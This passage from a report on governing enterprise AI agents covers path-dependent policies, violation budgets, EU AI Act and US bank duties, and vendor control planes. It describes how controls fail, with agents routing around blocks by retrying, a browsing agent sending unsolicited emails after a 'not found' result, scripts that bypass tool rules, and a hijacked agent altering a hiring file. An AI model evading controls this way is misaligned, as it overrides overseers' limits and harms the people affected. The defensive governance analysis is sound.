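| Read the customer database | 2 | no | 0 |
| Draft the report | 3 | no | 0 |
| Email it to an outside address | 3 | no | 1 |
| Same email, after approval | 3 | yes | 0.75 |

The email to the outside address scores 1, so the software pauses the run. An email to a colleague would have scored 0. Access permissions could not have distinguished the two emails if the writing agent was allowed to use email at all.

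The policies in the example also have some weaknesses. Approval doesn't lower the second policy's score, so the company still has to decide whether 0.75 is acceptable. The approval policy accepts any approval in the path, so permission to send an earlier message would also allow this one. A better rule would require approval for the particular draft and list of recipients.

The policies also depend on information passing between agents. The data agent read the customer records, but the writing agent sends the email, so the writing agent's own path doesn't include reading sensitive data. Kaptein and colleagues say that at least the highest sensitivity level should pass from one agent to another, but leave open what else should.

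A rule based on order alone will also catch innocent emails. If the same workflow emailed a public notice to a printing firm after the data agent had read the customer records, that email would also score 0.75. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a graph of which events may have influenced which others, across several agents. One of its rules blocks an outside message only if it depends on both sensitive data and untrusted input. The notice would pass if the agent that wrote it had received nothing from the customer database. This approach requires a record of what each agent received, which parent links in a trace don't provide.

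### Two agents and an information barrier

Banks separate the staff who advise on company deals from the staff who trade shares, so that confidential information about a deal can't influence trading. The two sides might each have an agent:

1. The advisory agent reads documents about a pending takeover, as it is allowed to.
2. It asks the trading agent for information about the target company.
3. The trading agent looks up the bank's positions, as it is allowed to, and replies.

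The advisory agent now holds both trading information and restricted deal data. The trading agent may also have learned from the request which company to watch. Each agent has used only data it had permission to use, and the trading agent's own path contains no reference to a takeover.

The shared information Σ makes the breach detectable. After step 1, the software records that the advisory agent has read data from one side of the barrier. At step 2, the proposed action involves the other side, so the information-barrier policy returns 1 and the bank can stop the request.

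These rules work only if the record of what an agent has done is up to date. In Kyvvu's product, changes to the shared record take time to reach every part of the system, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that the product may miss violations when many agents act at once. For example, if the advisory agent sends its request before the shared record shows what it has read, the request passes.

Peng and Wu show that the same problem can occur even if the agents don't communicate. If a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits and two agents each ask to spend one more, both checks can pass before either payment goes through, and the team will have spent 11. Their prototype, MasuGate, keeps the facts behind a decision valid until the action takes effect. In a scripted purchasing workflow without language models, it avoided violations that two existing governance tools allowed.

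MasuGate needs the cooperation of the system that holds the budget or inventory, which is hard to arrange across vendors. If the bank's two agents run on different companies' platforms, each platform may have only half of the path. Kaptein and colleagues note that some outside services supply logs but no way to intercept an action. With those services, the bank can detect a breach only afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues' framework also covers only agents within a single organisation.

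### Risk across a fleet

A company with many agents has to decide how much total risk to accept. Kaptein and colleagues express this problem as maximising the total value of completed tasks while keeping the expected number of violations at or below a budget, B. If the only goal were to limit violations, the best policy would be to block everything.

Suppose a company has 2,000 runs a day and each has a 0.1% chance of a violation. The expected number of violations is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 a day. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in a day is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. To bring the expected number down to 0.1 a day, the company would have to reduce the chance per run to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

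The expected number of violations stays the same if the runs aren't independent, but the risk can be very different. Suppose violations happen only when a faulty update makes all 2,000 runs leak data, which happens on one day in a thousand. The average is still two a day, although 999 days out of 1,000 have none. A budget based on the average would be the same in both cases, so a company should also limit how much can go wrong at once.

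Another flaw in the budget's definition is that it counts only the score at the last step of each task. If an agent emails restricted data and then writes a harmless log entry, the example policy for outgoing data returns 0 for the log entry, and the email doesn't count towards the budget. Using the highest score in the run would fix this.

Telukunta and colleagues propose counting actual failures instead of predicted ones. A target of 99.9% good decisions allows two bad ones in 2,000, and agents lose autonomy as they use up this allowance. This method doesn't require predicting probabilities, but a leak that nobody discovers doesn't count against the allowance.

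### Where the probabilities come from

Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem. Of the actions that score 0.7, 70% should actually be violations, and checking this takes many runs that someone has labelled as violations or not. For now, Kyvvu treats its product's scores as measures of severity. The 0.75 for the quarterly report is one such measure, since it comes from dividing one sensitivity rating by another.

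A company can estimate some probabilities by testing its tools. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) suggests running a tool on examples with known answers and taking the upper end of a confidence interval as its failure rate. If a redaction tool makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the company can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

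Combining such estimates is also difficult. In one of their examples, a file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, and an agent runs it through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time. The agent then merges the result with another file that has a 20% chance of being sensitive. If the events are independent, the chance that the merged file is sensitive is 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2%. But the tool might fail only on files that contain sensitive data, and only when the second file is clean. The chance would then be 10% + 20% = 30%. A company that blocks files at 30% would block the merged file only in the second case.

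Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper limit that holds however the events are connected. The calculation took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for two sets of agent tasks. They generated the input probabilities at random, so the experiment did not test whether anyone can obtain realistic ones. On long runs that merge many files, the upper limit can get too close to 100% to help the company decide, even when every initial probability is small.

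### Tests of later systems

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, provide the best evidence that path-dependent rules improve on permissions. In their system, a language model reads the user's request and writes a rule for the allowed sequence of tool calls before the agent starts. For a request to pay an invoice, the rule might require the agent to read the invoice, then pay only the supplier and amount listed on it. They compared these rules with a simple list of allowed tools for each task, assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent.

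On a benchmark of short tasks, the sequence rules blocked 93–95% of attacks and the lists blocked 83–87%. On longer tasks, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, the figures were 65% and 32%. This supports the claim that an agent's path of actions matters, especially for long tasks. But about a third of the attacks on long tasks still got past the sequence rules, mostly because the harm was in the content of a permitted action. For example, a hijacked agent could change a rejection to "strong hire" in a file it was supposed to write.

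With the rules, agents finished only one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks, depending on the model. Checking a fixed rule took less than a millisecond, but writing the rules took an average of 148 seconds per long task with one model. For a routine workflow such as the quarterly report, a company could avoid most of this delay by writing the rules once and reusing them.

False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Sistla and colleagues' system blocked every attack whose actions it could fully trace, but it also blocked 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on another. If two of a company's 2,000 daily runs were violations, the system would block about 46 to 100 legitimate runs to catch them. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that companies log what a new policy would block before enforcing it.

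*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six alternatives to blocking: pausing, escalating, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it, and rolling it back. In the quarterly-report workflow, the software could remove the outside address and send the report to everyone else. Tallam's design also limits an agent to actions that everyone in the chain of delegation is allowed to take, so the writing agent could never do more than the finance manager who made the request. The core software decides in microseconds, but Tallam has not tested the full system on a live agent.

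An agent may respond to a block by looking for another route. On the long tasks, Tiffany and colleagues found that agents recovered from 84% of blocks within one retry, which is good if the new route is legitimate. They also describe a case where a web-browsing agent got a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents don't plan their way around the rules, but call this assumption fragile. Even without such planning, an agent can get around a rule by persistently trying other routes.

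Code gives an agent the most ways around a rule. If a rule covers the company's email tool, an agent that writes its own script to send email may never trigger it. Sistla and colleagues deal with this by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system and recording its actions at the operating-system level. They keep the changes only if the rules allow them. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the system cautiously assumes that data has moved between them. It also can't follow data through database queries in detail, and the quarterly report gets all its figures from databases.

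Some requirements don't belong in runtime rules. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) suggests asking whether the company can observe the event in time, whether the rule is clear enough to automate, whether stopping the action would defeat the task, and whether records could later show what happened. A ban on sending customer names to outside addresses is a good candidate for automatic enforcement, but the requirement that the report give a fair picture of the quarter is too vague.

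## What laws and regulators require companies to record and oversee

Most companies can decide which runtime rules their agents follow and which traces to keep. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which requires logging, human oversight and monitoring for certain uses of AI. Most of these duties don't start until December 2027. US bank supervisors have expected similar practices for statistical models since 2011, but they left agents out when they revised their guidance in 2026. The other official texts on monitoring and agents are advice from NIST, Singapore and the cyber agencies of five countries.

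### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The Act's monitoring duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are parts of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The others are used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A model that scores loan applicants is therefore high-risk, while a workflow that drafts a quarterly report probably isn't.

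The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, gives the definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting a system into service includes using it in-house, so a lender that builds and uses its own scoring model is both a provider and a deployer.

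Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

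Providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant. A lender would probably need to log every score with its inputs and model version to be able to investigate complaints. Article 12 doesn't mention sampling, but a lender that kept only a random 1% of its scores would find it hard to argue that it had complied.

Providers and deployers must both keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless another law, such as data-protection law, sets a different one. Because the period depends on the system's purpose, the lender has grounds to keep its records until it knows which borrowers defaulted.

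Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its results and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not specify how much time a reviewer needs or what share of errors a reviewer should catch. A reviewer who approves every request within seconds is clearly not overseeing the system effectively, but a regulator would need records of approval times to prove it.

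Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system based on those instructions. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a scoring model that discriminates against a group of applicants could qualify. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

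The instructions a deployer follows limit how well it can monitor an AI system. For example, a lender instructed to check accuracy but not how scores differ between groups can follow its instructions and still miss discrimination.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review experience from the system's use after a sale so that it can correct faults, and to have a written plan for doing so. This may be difficult for a provider that sells a scoring model to lenders, because only the lenders know who repaid. Deployers have to pass information to the provider "where relevant", but a provider that needs repayment data every month should put that in the contract.

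### When the duties start

Most of these duties were meant to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

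On paper, Article 72 has applied since August 2026, because the postponement covers only three sections of the Act and Article 72 is in a different chapter. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so Article 72 will probably have no practical effect until they apply. The European Commission's timetable fits this reading, since its guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027. The template will be voluntary, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan.

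A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date has to comply with the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A lender whose scoring model is drifting therefore has an incentive to keep it, because a better replacement would come under the rules. Whether retraining the same model on newer data counts as a significant change will probably depend on how much the retraining alters the model.

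### Who is the provider when several firms are involved

Suppose the company with the quarterly-report workflow gets its language model from one firm, its orchestrator from a second and its email tool from a third. If the workflow only reports on the business, the high-risk duties probably don't apply to any of these companies. The Act still requires the company using the workflow to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it, as it does for all AI systems. Data-protection law also applies to the customer records. If personal data leaves the company in the report, the company may have to notify a regulator within 72 hours of finding out, and a trace would help it establish whose data was included.

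The position changes if the company starts using the workflow to rank its sales staff and set their bonuses. Judging workers' performance falls under employment in Annex III, so the workflow would become high-risk. The duties would then depend on who put the system together and under whose name:

| Firm | Likely role | What it must be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | Supplier | The information and technical access in its written agreement with the provider |
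| Orchestrator vendor, if the company built the workflow | Supplier | The same |
| Orchestrator vendor, if it sells a finished staff-ranking system | Provider | Technical documentation, instructions for use, a monitoring plan, and the logs it controls |
| Maker of the email tool | Supplier | What its written agreement specifies, or nothing if the tool is free and open-source |
| The company, if it bought the finished system | Deployer | The logs it controls, the names of the people in charge of oversight, evidence of monitoring, and notice to the workers |
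| The company, if it built the workflow | Provider and deployer | Everything in the two rows for a provider and a deployer |

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a system it didn't build if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the orchestrator vendor had sold a general office assistant and the company used it to rank staff, the company would take over the provider's duties. The vendor would have to give the company technical documentation, explain known failures and let it test the system.

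The vendor can avoid this by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and many vendors will probably say so in their terms. The company would then have a provider's duties without the right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. It might still have recourse to another part of Article 25, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI system, model or tool for it. That part contains no such exemption, but nobody yet knows how regulators will reconcile the two parts. The European Union also made breaches of both duties punishable by fines.

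Firms must keep only the logs under their control, which leaves another gap. If a company builds the workflow and the orchestrator vendor stores the traces on its own servers, the company is the provider but doesn't control the logs. The vendor, as a supplier, has no direct duty to keep them. The company therefore needs a contract that lets it export complete traces or requires the vendor to keep them for as long as the company would have to.

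The firms may also have different supervisors. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If one firm supplied both the language model and the finished staff-ranking system, the AI Office would supervise that firm, while a national authority would supervise the company using the system. The AI Office can order a firm to explain its system and to keep any data needed for an investigation.

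### Model risk management in US banks

US banks have a longer history of monitoring models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, such as credit scores.

SR 11-7 advised banks to keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. People who neither built nor used a model were to validate it by examining its logic, data and results, and they needed enough authority to get problems fixed. Banks were also to keep checking that models in use worked as intended, and to compare the models' predictions with what happened.

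The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The consultancy Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* finds that the new guidance keeps the core of the old framework, including for models that banks buy from other firms. The main change is that a model's importance now determines how thoroughly a bank should validate it. *SR 26-2*, a summary by the software vendor Domino, contrasts this with validating models on a fixed annual cycle.

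The guidance has less force than a law. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they will if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks another rule.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to a footnote quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. It still covers other AI models, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. Banks are still expected to supervise agents. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's commentary, notes that the footnote's next sentence says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

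This division is hard to apply when an agent and a conventional model work together. Suppose an agent reads an applicant's payslips and enters the income into a credit model. If it enters monthly income as annual income, the model will calculate correctly from the wrong numbers. SR 26-2 covers the credit model, whose monitoring might detect the error as input drift, but it doesn't cover the agent that caused the error. A sensible bank would put both in the same inventory and test them together, but the guidance doesn't call for this.

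As of 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that the regulators still planned to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI, so specific guidance on agents was probably a long way off.

### Advice from NIST, Singapore and the cyber agencies

Companies outside banking and the EU's high-risk categories have mostly advice to follow. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4) doesn't set requirements or recommend particular methods. A company can use the report's six categories as a checklist but can't claim to comply with it. Rao and colleagues quote practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor systems after release.

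Singapore's framework for agents is more practical. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement of 22 January, presents it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help end users act responsibly under the framework. For the quarterly report, the company would decide which databases and recipients the agents can reach before turning them on, and name the person responsible for the email.

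IMDA, the regulator that wrote the framework, revised it on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the new version includes case studies of how organisations dealt with multi-agent systems, agents from other firms and automation bias. Case studies can show what is feasible, but companies that agree to appear in them are unlikely to be typical.

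The third text is guidance from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber agency, announced it on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to keep agents visible once they are running. According to the trade publication TechNation, the risks they identify include obscure event records. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* reports that the agencies recommend starting with lower-risk tasks.

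The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest that companies consider whether they need an agent at all. For repetitive tasks, a simpler solution may be less risky, and sometimes the company can drop the task altogether. For the quarterly report, an ordinary script could run the same revenue queries every quarter, leaving only the drafting to the language model. This would remove the data agent and the risk that it reads customer records it doesn't need.

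None of these texts is binding unless a customer writes it into a contract. Vendors that advertise compliance with them can therefore only mean that their product supports some of the recommendations.

### Where several agents act together

The AI Act contains little about agents as such. The Digital Omnibus mentions agentic AI once, in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The codes show which technologies a body is competent to assess and add no duties for companies that use agents.

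The Act's general duties apply to agents, but they apply to each AI system, and the definition of a system doesn't make clear whether an orchestrator and two agents are one system or three. If the staff-ranking workflow is one system, its provider must ensure that the logs cover everything relevant to risk, which would probably include what the data agent passed to the writing agent. If it is three systems from three providers, each provider could keep adequate logs of its own part without anyone having to record the handoff or use a common identifier, and the company could be left unable to connect the three logs.

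The Act does address interaction between AI systems. Providers must make high-risk systems as resilient as possible to errors caused by interaction with other systems. They must also account for foreseeable misuse that results from such interaction and, where relevant, analyse the interaction in their monitoring after sale. These duties fall on the provider of each system, who may not know what customers will connect to it. A vendor can test its writing agent with a few common data agents, but only the company that combines the agents can test the combination it uses.

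Article 14, on human oversight, has the same problem. It requires a way to stop a high-risk system safely, but has no rule for work already handed to another firm's agent. Stopping the orchestrator would satisfy a narrow reading of the article even if the writing agent still sent the email. Article 12 does not explicitly require a system that combines several models by vote to record how each one voted, though a careful provider would log the votes as events relevant to risk.

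The 2011 bank guidance was ahead of the newer texts in asking banks to consider the combined risk of their models, including how models depended on each other and whether shared data or assumptions could make several fail at once. The same question applies to agents that run on the same language model, but SR 26-2 excludes those agents. Singapore's revised framework addresses multi-agent systems, but only as advice.

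For now, companies have to cover much of this through contracts. A company that combines agents from different firms should require each supplier to pass on a shared trace identifier, record what its agent received and sent, and stop work in progress on request. It should also name one person responsible for the whole workflow, since none of these texts clearly makes any supplier responsible for it.

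## What the cloud and software platforms offer

A company that combines agents from several firms could rely less on contracts if one product could track and stop all the agents. In 2026 Microsoft, Google and Amazon each released products that do part of this. These products, usually called control planes, combine a registry, agent identities, permissions and monitoring for many agents. Each works best with agents that run on its maker's platform.

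Most of what outsiders know about these products comes from the companies that sell them. The companies' documentation is good evidence of which functions exist and which are still in preview (available to try before official release), but not of how many faults the functions catch.

### One agent in Microsoft Agent 365

Suppose the company with the quarterly-report workflow built its writing agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little code, and runs its data agent on Amazon's cloud. The company then buys Agent 365, which Microsoft released on 1 May 2026. Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance* lists Agent 365 at $15 per user per month, and the larger Microsoft 365 E7 subscription also includes it.

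The licences are per person, and Microsoft recommends one for everyone who uses, owns, manages or sponsors an agent. If ten people in finance use the workflow, the company pays $1,800 a year. If 1,000 employees use an office assistant, the company pays $180,000 a year, even though it has only one agent to monitor.

The writing agent appears in the registry because Agent 365 automatically includes agents built with Microsoft's own tools. In November, Microsoft (2026) reported that customers had registered more than 50 million agents since May. This is fast adoption, but a registered agent may be idle, and the figure doesn't show how many agents anyone monitors.

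The agent also gets a credential in Entra, which many companies already use for employees' accounts. The mail server can then log the writing agent's actions under the agent's name instead of the finance manager's. The company can set conditions on the credential, such as refusing access when the agent's risk rating is high. In November, Microsoft also announced controls that restrict a risky agent without locking out the employee it works for.

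Before installing the agent, an administrator reviews the permissions it requests and chooses who may use it. If the agent's owner leaves the company, the administrator can name a new one, although Microsoft supports this for shared agents only if they come from Copilot Studio or its simpler Agent Builder. The new owner also gets access to any files the old owner uploaded, so the company should check those files first.

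Agent 365 displays agents on a map, grouped by the platform they came from, and counts those that have no owner or a high security risk. Another view, in preview, shows one agent with lines to its users and tools. Thicker lines mean more activity, and the software highlights a tool if more than 1% of calls to it result in an error.

This would help an administrator find a broken email tool. It would be less useful for the report that went outside, because an email that the mail server accepts probably doesn't count as an exception. The view also adds up activity over 7 or 30 days, so an engineer would still need the trace of the specific run. Microsoft says the tool call count may look too high because it can include connection setup messages. In June, large customers could not filter the main map by usage. The documentation gave the limit as 4,000 agents in one place and 4,000 users in another.

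Security alerts come mainly from Defender, Microsoft's threat-detection product. In May, Microsoft planned a June preview in which Defender would block a coding agent that tried to steal data and would send the security team an alert with the context. These alerts are meant for attacks and risky access, so a report with the wrong revenue figure would not trigger one.

Defender and Intune, which manages employees' devices, can also look for agents that nobody registered. They started with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on a user's own computer, and Microsoft planned to add others such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The search covers Windows devices that the company manages, so it would not find an agent that an employee runs on a home computer.

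The effect of the "block" button depends on where an agent was built. If the company blocks the writing agent, employees can no longer use it in Microsoft's Copilot assistant or in other products such as Outlook and Teams. But blocking an agent built in SharePoint or in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for professional developers, only affects its availability in Copilot Chat, so a Foundry agent that another program starts every night would presumably keep running.

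A stronger method is to disable the agent's Entra credential. *Automations for Microsoft Agent 365*, documentation from the governance vendor Rencore, calls this a kill switch. The switch disables the blueprint, the template for a group of agent identities. Systems that rely on Entra should then refuse the agent, though an access token it already holds may work until it expires. The agent could also still log in to a database that accepts a separate password.

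Both methods stop an agent, but neither can block one email and allow the next. Agent 365 also has network controls that can restrict agents to approved web destinations and filter risky file transfers. These controls are closer to what a company would want for the quarterly report, but the writing agent connects to an approved mail server, so a destination rule would also have to check the recipients.

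### Listing an agent and controlling it

The data agent is harder to include because it runs on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building AI applications. The administrator gives Agent 365 a key to the company's Amazon account, and Agent 365 copies the agents it finds into its registry. In the instructions Microsoft had published by June, the key needed permission to list, run and delete agents, but not to read their logs, so the company gave Agent 365 broad control over its agents without gaining a view of their past runs. Scheduled imports were due in a later release, so an administrator had to start each import, and the registry could miss agents created after the last one.

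In April, Microsoft (2026) planned to release the import function officially in July. By November, more platforms were connected, and Microsoft was giving Entra credentials to agents from eleven of them, including Amazon, Google, Salesforce, ServiceNow, OpenAI and Anthropic. It expected to finish issuing the credentials in December. They were still in preview, and what customers could do with them varied by platform. Some connections no longer needed a stored key.

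Once the data agent is in the registry, the company can see where it came from, who owns it and which tools it uses. The company can see what the agent was asked and what it did only if the source platform supplies that data, and can act on the agent from the registry only if the platform supports it. An agent from another vendor can therefore be listed in the registry even though the company can't see its steps or stop it from there.

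Giving the data agent an Entra credential helps only partly. If the agent reads the customer database with an Amazon credential, revoking the Entra credential does not remove that access. The company would have to stop the agent in Amazon's console or change the permissions on the database.

The same gap can affect agents that a company builds itself. *What Microsoft Agent 365 Does For Custom Agents (Claude)* describes how the consultancy eGroup connected a custom agent based on Anthropic's Claude. The agent appeared in the registry immediately, but its activity page stayed empty until developers added recording code and connected each conversation to a real user. An empty page could mean that nobody used the agent or that nobody was recording its activity.

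Microsoft's Agent 365 map separately counts "unmanaged agents", those without its risk protection and observability. A manager who reads only the total will overestimate how many agents are under control. One way to check whether listed agents are under control is to start a harmless run of one from each platform, then try to open its steps and stop it halfway.

### Google's gateway

Google puts more of the control in the network. Its Agent Registry lists approved agents, tools and other destinations, and its Agent Gateway checks that list when an agent tries to connect. By default, Google Cloud blocks every connection unless a policy allows that agent to reach that destination. Agents behind the gateway can't use an unregistered tool, even if the tool never shows up in an inventory.

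For the quarterly report, the company would give the data agent access to the two databases and the writing agent access to the mail server. It could then add what Google calls semantic governance policies, which are rules in ordinary language about how agents may use tools. One rule might forbid agents from sending customer data outside the company. Google says these policies can stop unsafe combinations of tools, which access permissions alone can't do.

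Rules written in ordinary language are convenient but ambiguous. A rule against sharing data outside the company, for example, may not make clear whether it covers the company's auditors, who are outsiders but may have a right to the data. The software has to interpret the rule in such cases, so the company should test it on examples before relying on it. Google lets customers run access controls in audit mode, which records what the gateway would have blocked without blocking it. This works well for an agent that runs all day, but a workflow that runs four times a year would need test runs, because a bad rule could take a year to show up in real ones.

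The gateway can also scan prompts and tool responses for hidden instructions and set shared limits on token use. All of these controls apply only to traffic that passes through the gateway. Google also has a version for Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, which was in limited preview in November. A company can use this version to apply Google's rules to its own agents on another cloud, but it would not cover agents that Salesforce or Microsoft runs on its own servers.

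### Amazon's registry and Greenlight

Amazon divides AI monitoring among several products. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released AWS Agent Registry on 31 August 2026 as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. *What Is AWS Agent Registry?* (Winks, 2026) says that each entry starts as a draft and needs approval before other developers can find it. The registry can also detect unregistered agents across all of a company's Amazon accounts, but only those that run on AgentCore, so it would miss an agent on an ordinary rented server.

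Approval shows that an agent's entry has the right format, an owner and a version, and that it passed whatever review the company set up, but not that the agent's answers are right. For example, if the finance department changes its definition of revenue, an approved data agent may still use the old one. Winks writes for Atlan, which sells software for keeping such definitions current, but the point applies equally to Microsoft's and Google's registries.

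The registry doesn't block anything either. AWS leaves blocking to AgentCore's gateway and separate access controls. In early December, AWS announced Greenlight. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) describes it as a preview service that turns a customer's policies into fixed rules for agents.

CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), from the Chinese trade press, explains how Greenlight works. A team describes its rules in ordinary language, and a language model drafts formal versions of them. Greenlight then uses automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic, to check whether any sequence of the agent's tool calls could break a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. When the agent runs, a gateway checks each tool call and blocks any that the rules don't allow.

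Like *The Two Boundaries*, AWS argues for fixed rules because small errors add up. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports an example from Matt Garman, the head of AWS, in which an agent with a 0.1% error rate succeeds only about 35% of the time over 1,000 loops. The figure is closer to 37%, and the calculation again assumes that errors are independent, and also that any one of them ruins the task.

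Even if those assumptions hold, Greenlight would not bring the success rate back to 100%, because it can prevent only errors that break a rule. An agent that converts revenue at the wrong exchange rate has probably broken no rule, but the report would still be wrong.

The proofs also depend on several assumptions, which Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research, credits AWS with listing openly. Greenlight relies on tools reporting accurately what they did, so it can't correct an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a name doesn't cover other spellings. The permission check applies to the gateway the customer specifies and doesn't rule out access to a different one. Dickson also notes that the mathematics can prove that rules are consistent but not that they are right.

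With the quarterly report, for example, Greenlight might prove that no sequence of calls can send it to an address outside an approved list of domains. If someone put a former supplier's domain on the list by mistake, the proof would still hold. Greenlight also drafts rules partly from an agent's past behaviour, so a bad pattern could end up in the rules unless the person approving them notices it.

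AWS plans for Greenlight to eventually support systems of several agents. Until Greenlight can connect what the data agent read with what the writing agent sends, the company would need a rule on the writing agent alone, such as requiring approval for every outside address.

AWS also previewed identities for individual agents and spending limits in dollars, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). In *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight* (2026), an analysis for Frontier, Hinchcliffe warns that the products announced at the same event ranged from services available immediately to promises for 2027. Buyers therefore need to check whether each function is available yet.

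The table compares the three platforms as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Microsoft Agent 365 | Google's Agent Platform | Amazon's AgentCore, Agent Registry and Greenlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovers unregistered agents | On Microsoft's platforms, connected clouds and Windows devices, partly in preview | The gateway refuses unapproved connections, whether or not it can identify the tool | Only agents that run on AgentCore |
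| Records full traces | On supported platforms, once the agent sends its activity | The gateway records network traffic; steps inside an agent need separate recording | Through AgentCore's separate tracing function; the registry logs changes to its own entries |
| Blocks before an action | Some web destinations and file transfers; some coding agents in preview | Yes, for traffic through the gateway | Yes, for calls through the gateway; Greenlight's checks are in preview |
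| Covers rival platforms | Lists agents from many of them, with varying control | Customers' own Kubernetes clusters, in limited preview | Accepts manual entries; Greenlight also works with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex |
| Release | 1 May | Registry in late July | Registry on 31 August; Greenlight in preview |
| Price | $15 per user per month | By usage | By usage |

### Business applications and model developers

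Salesforce sells software for managing customers, and ServiceNow sells software for internal services such as IT support. Both let companies build and run agents inside these applications. In 2025, Salesforce added a Command Center for monitoring its agents, and ServiceNow introduced its AI Control Tower, a central place to manage its own and other vendors' agents.

Unlike an outside registry, an application holds the records that agents try to change, so it can enforce a rule such as a maximum discount no matter which agent makes the request. But its logs may not show why the agent made the request.

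*Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) describes a Microsoft demonstration in which an employee puts a Teams conversation and an Outlook thread next to a Salesforce sales record and lets Copilot update the record. Salesforce still controls which changes the employee may make, while Microsoft manages the conversation and the emails. If the update is wrong, the employee's company needs evidence from both firms. Salesforce's log could show what changed and under whose account, and Microsoft's could show what Copilot had read.

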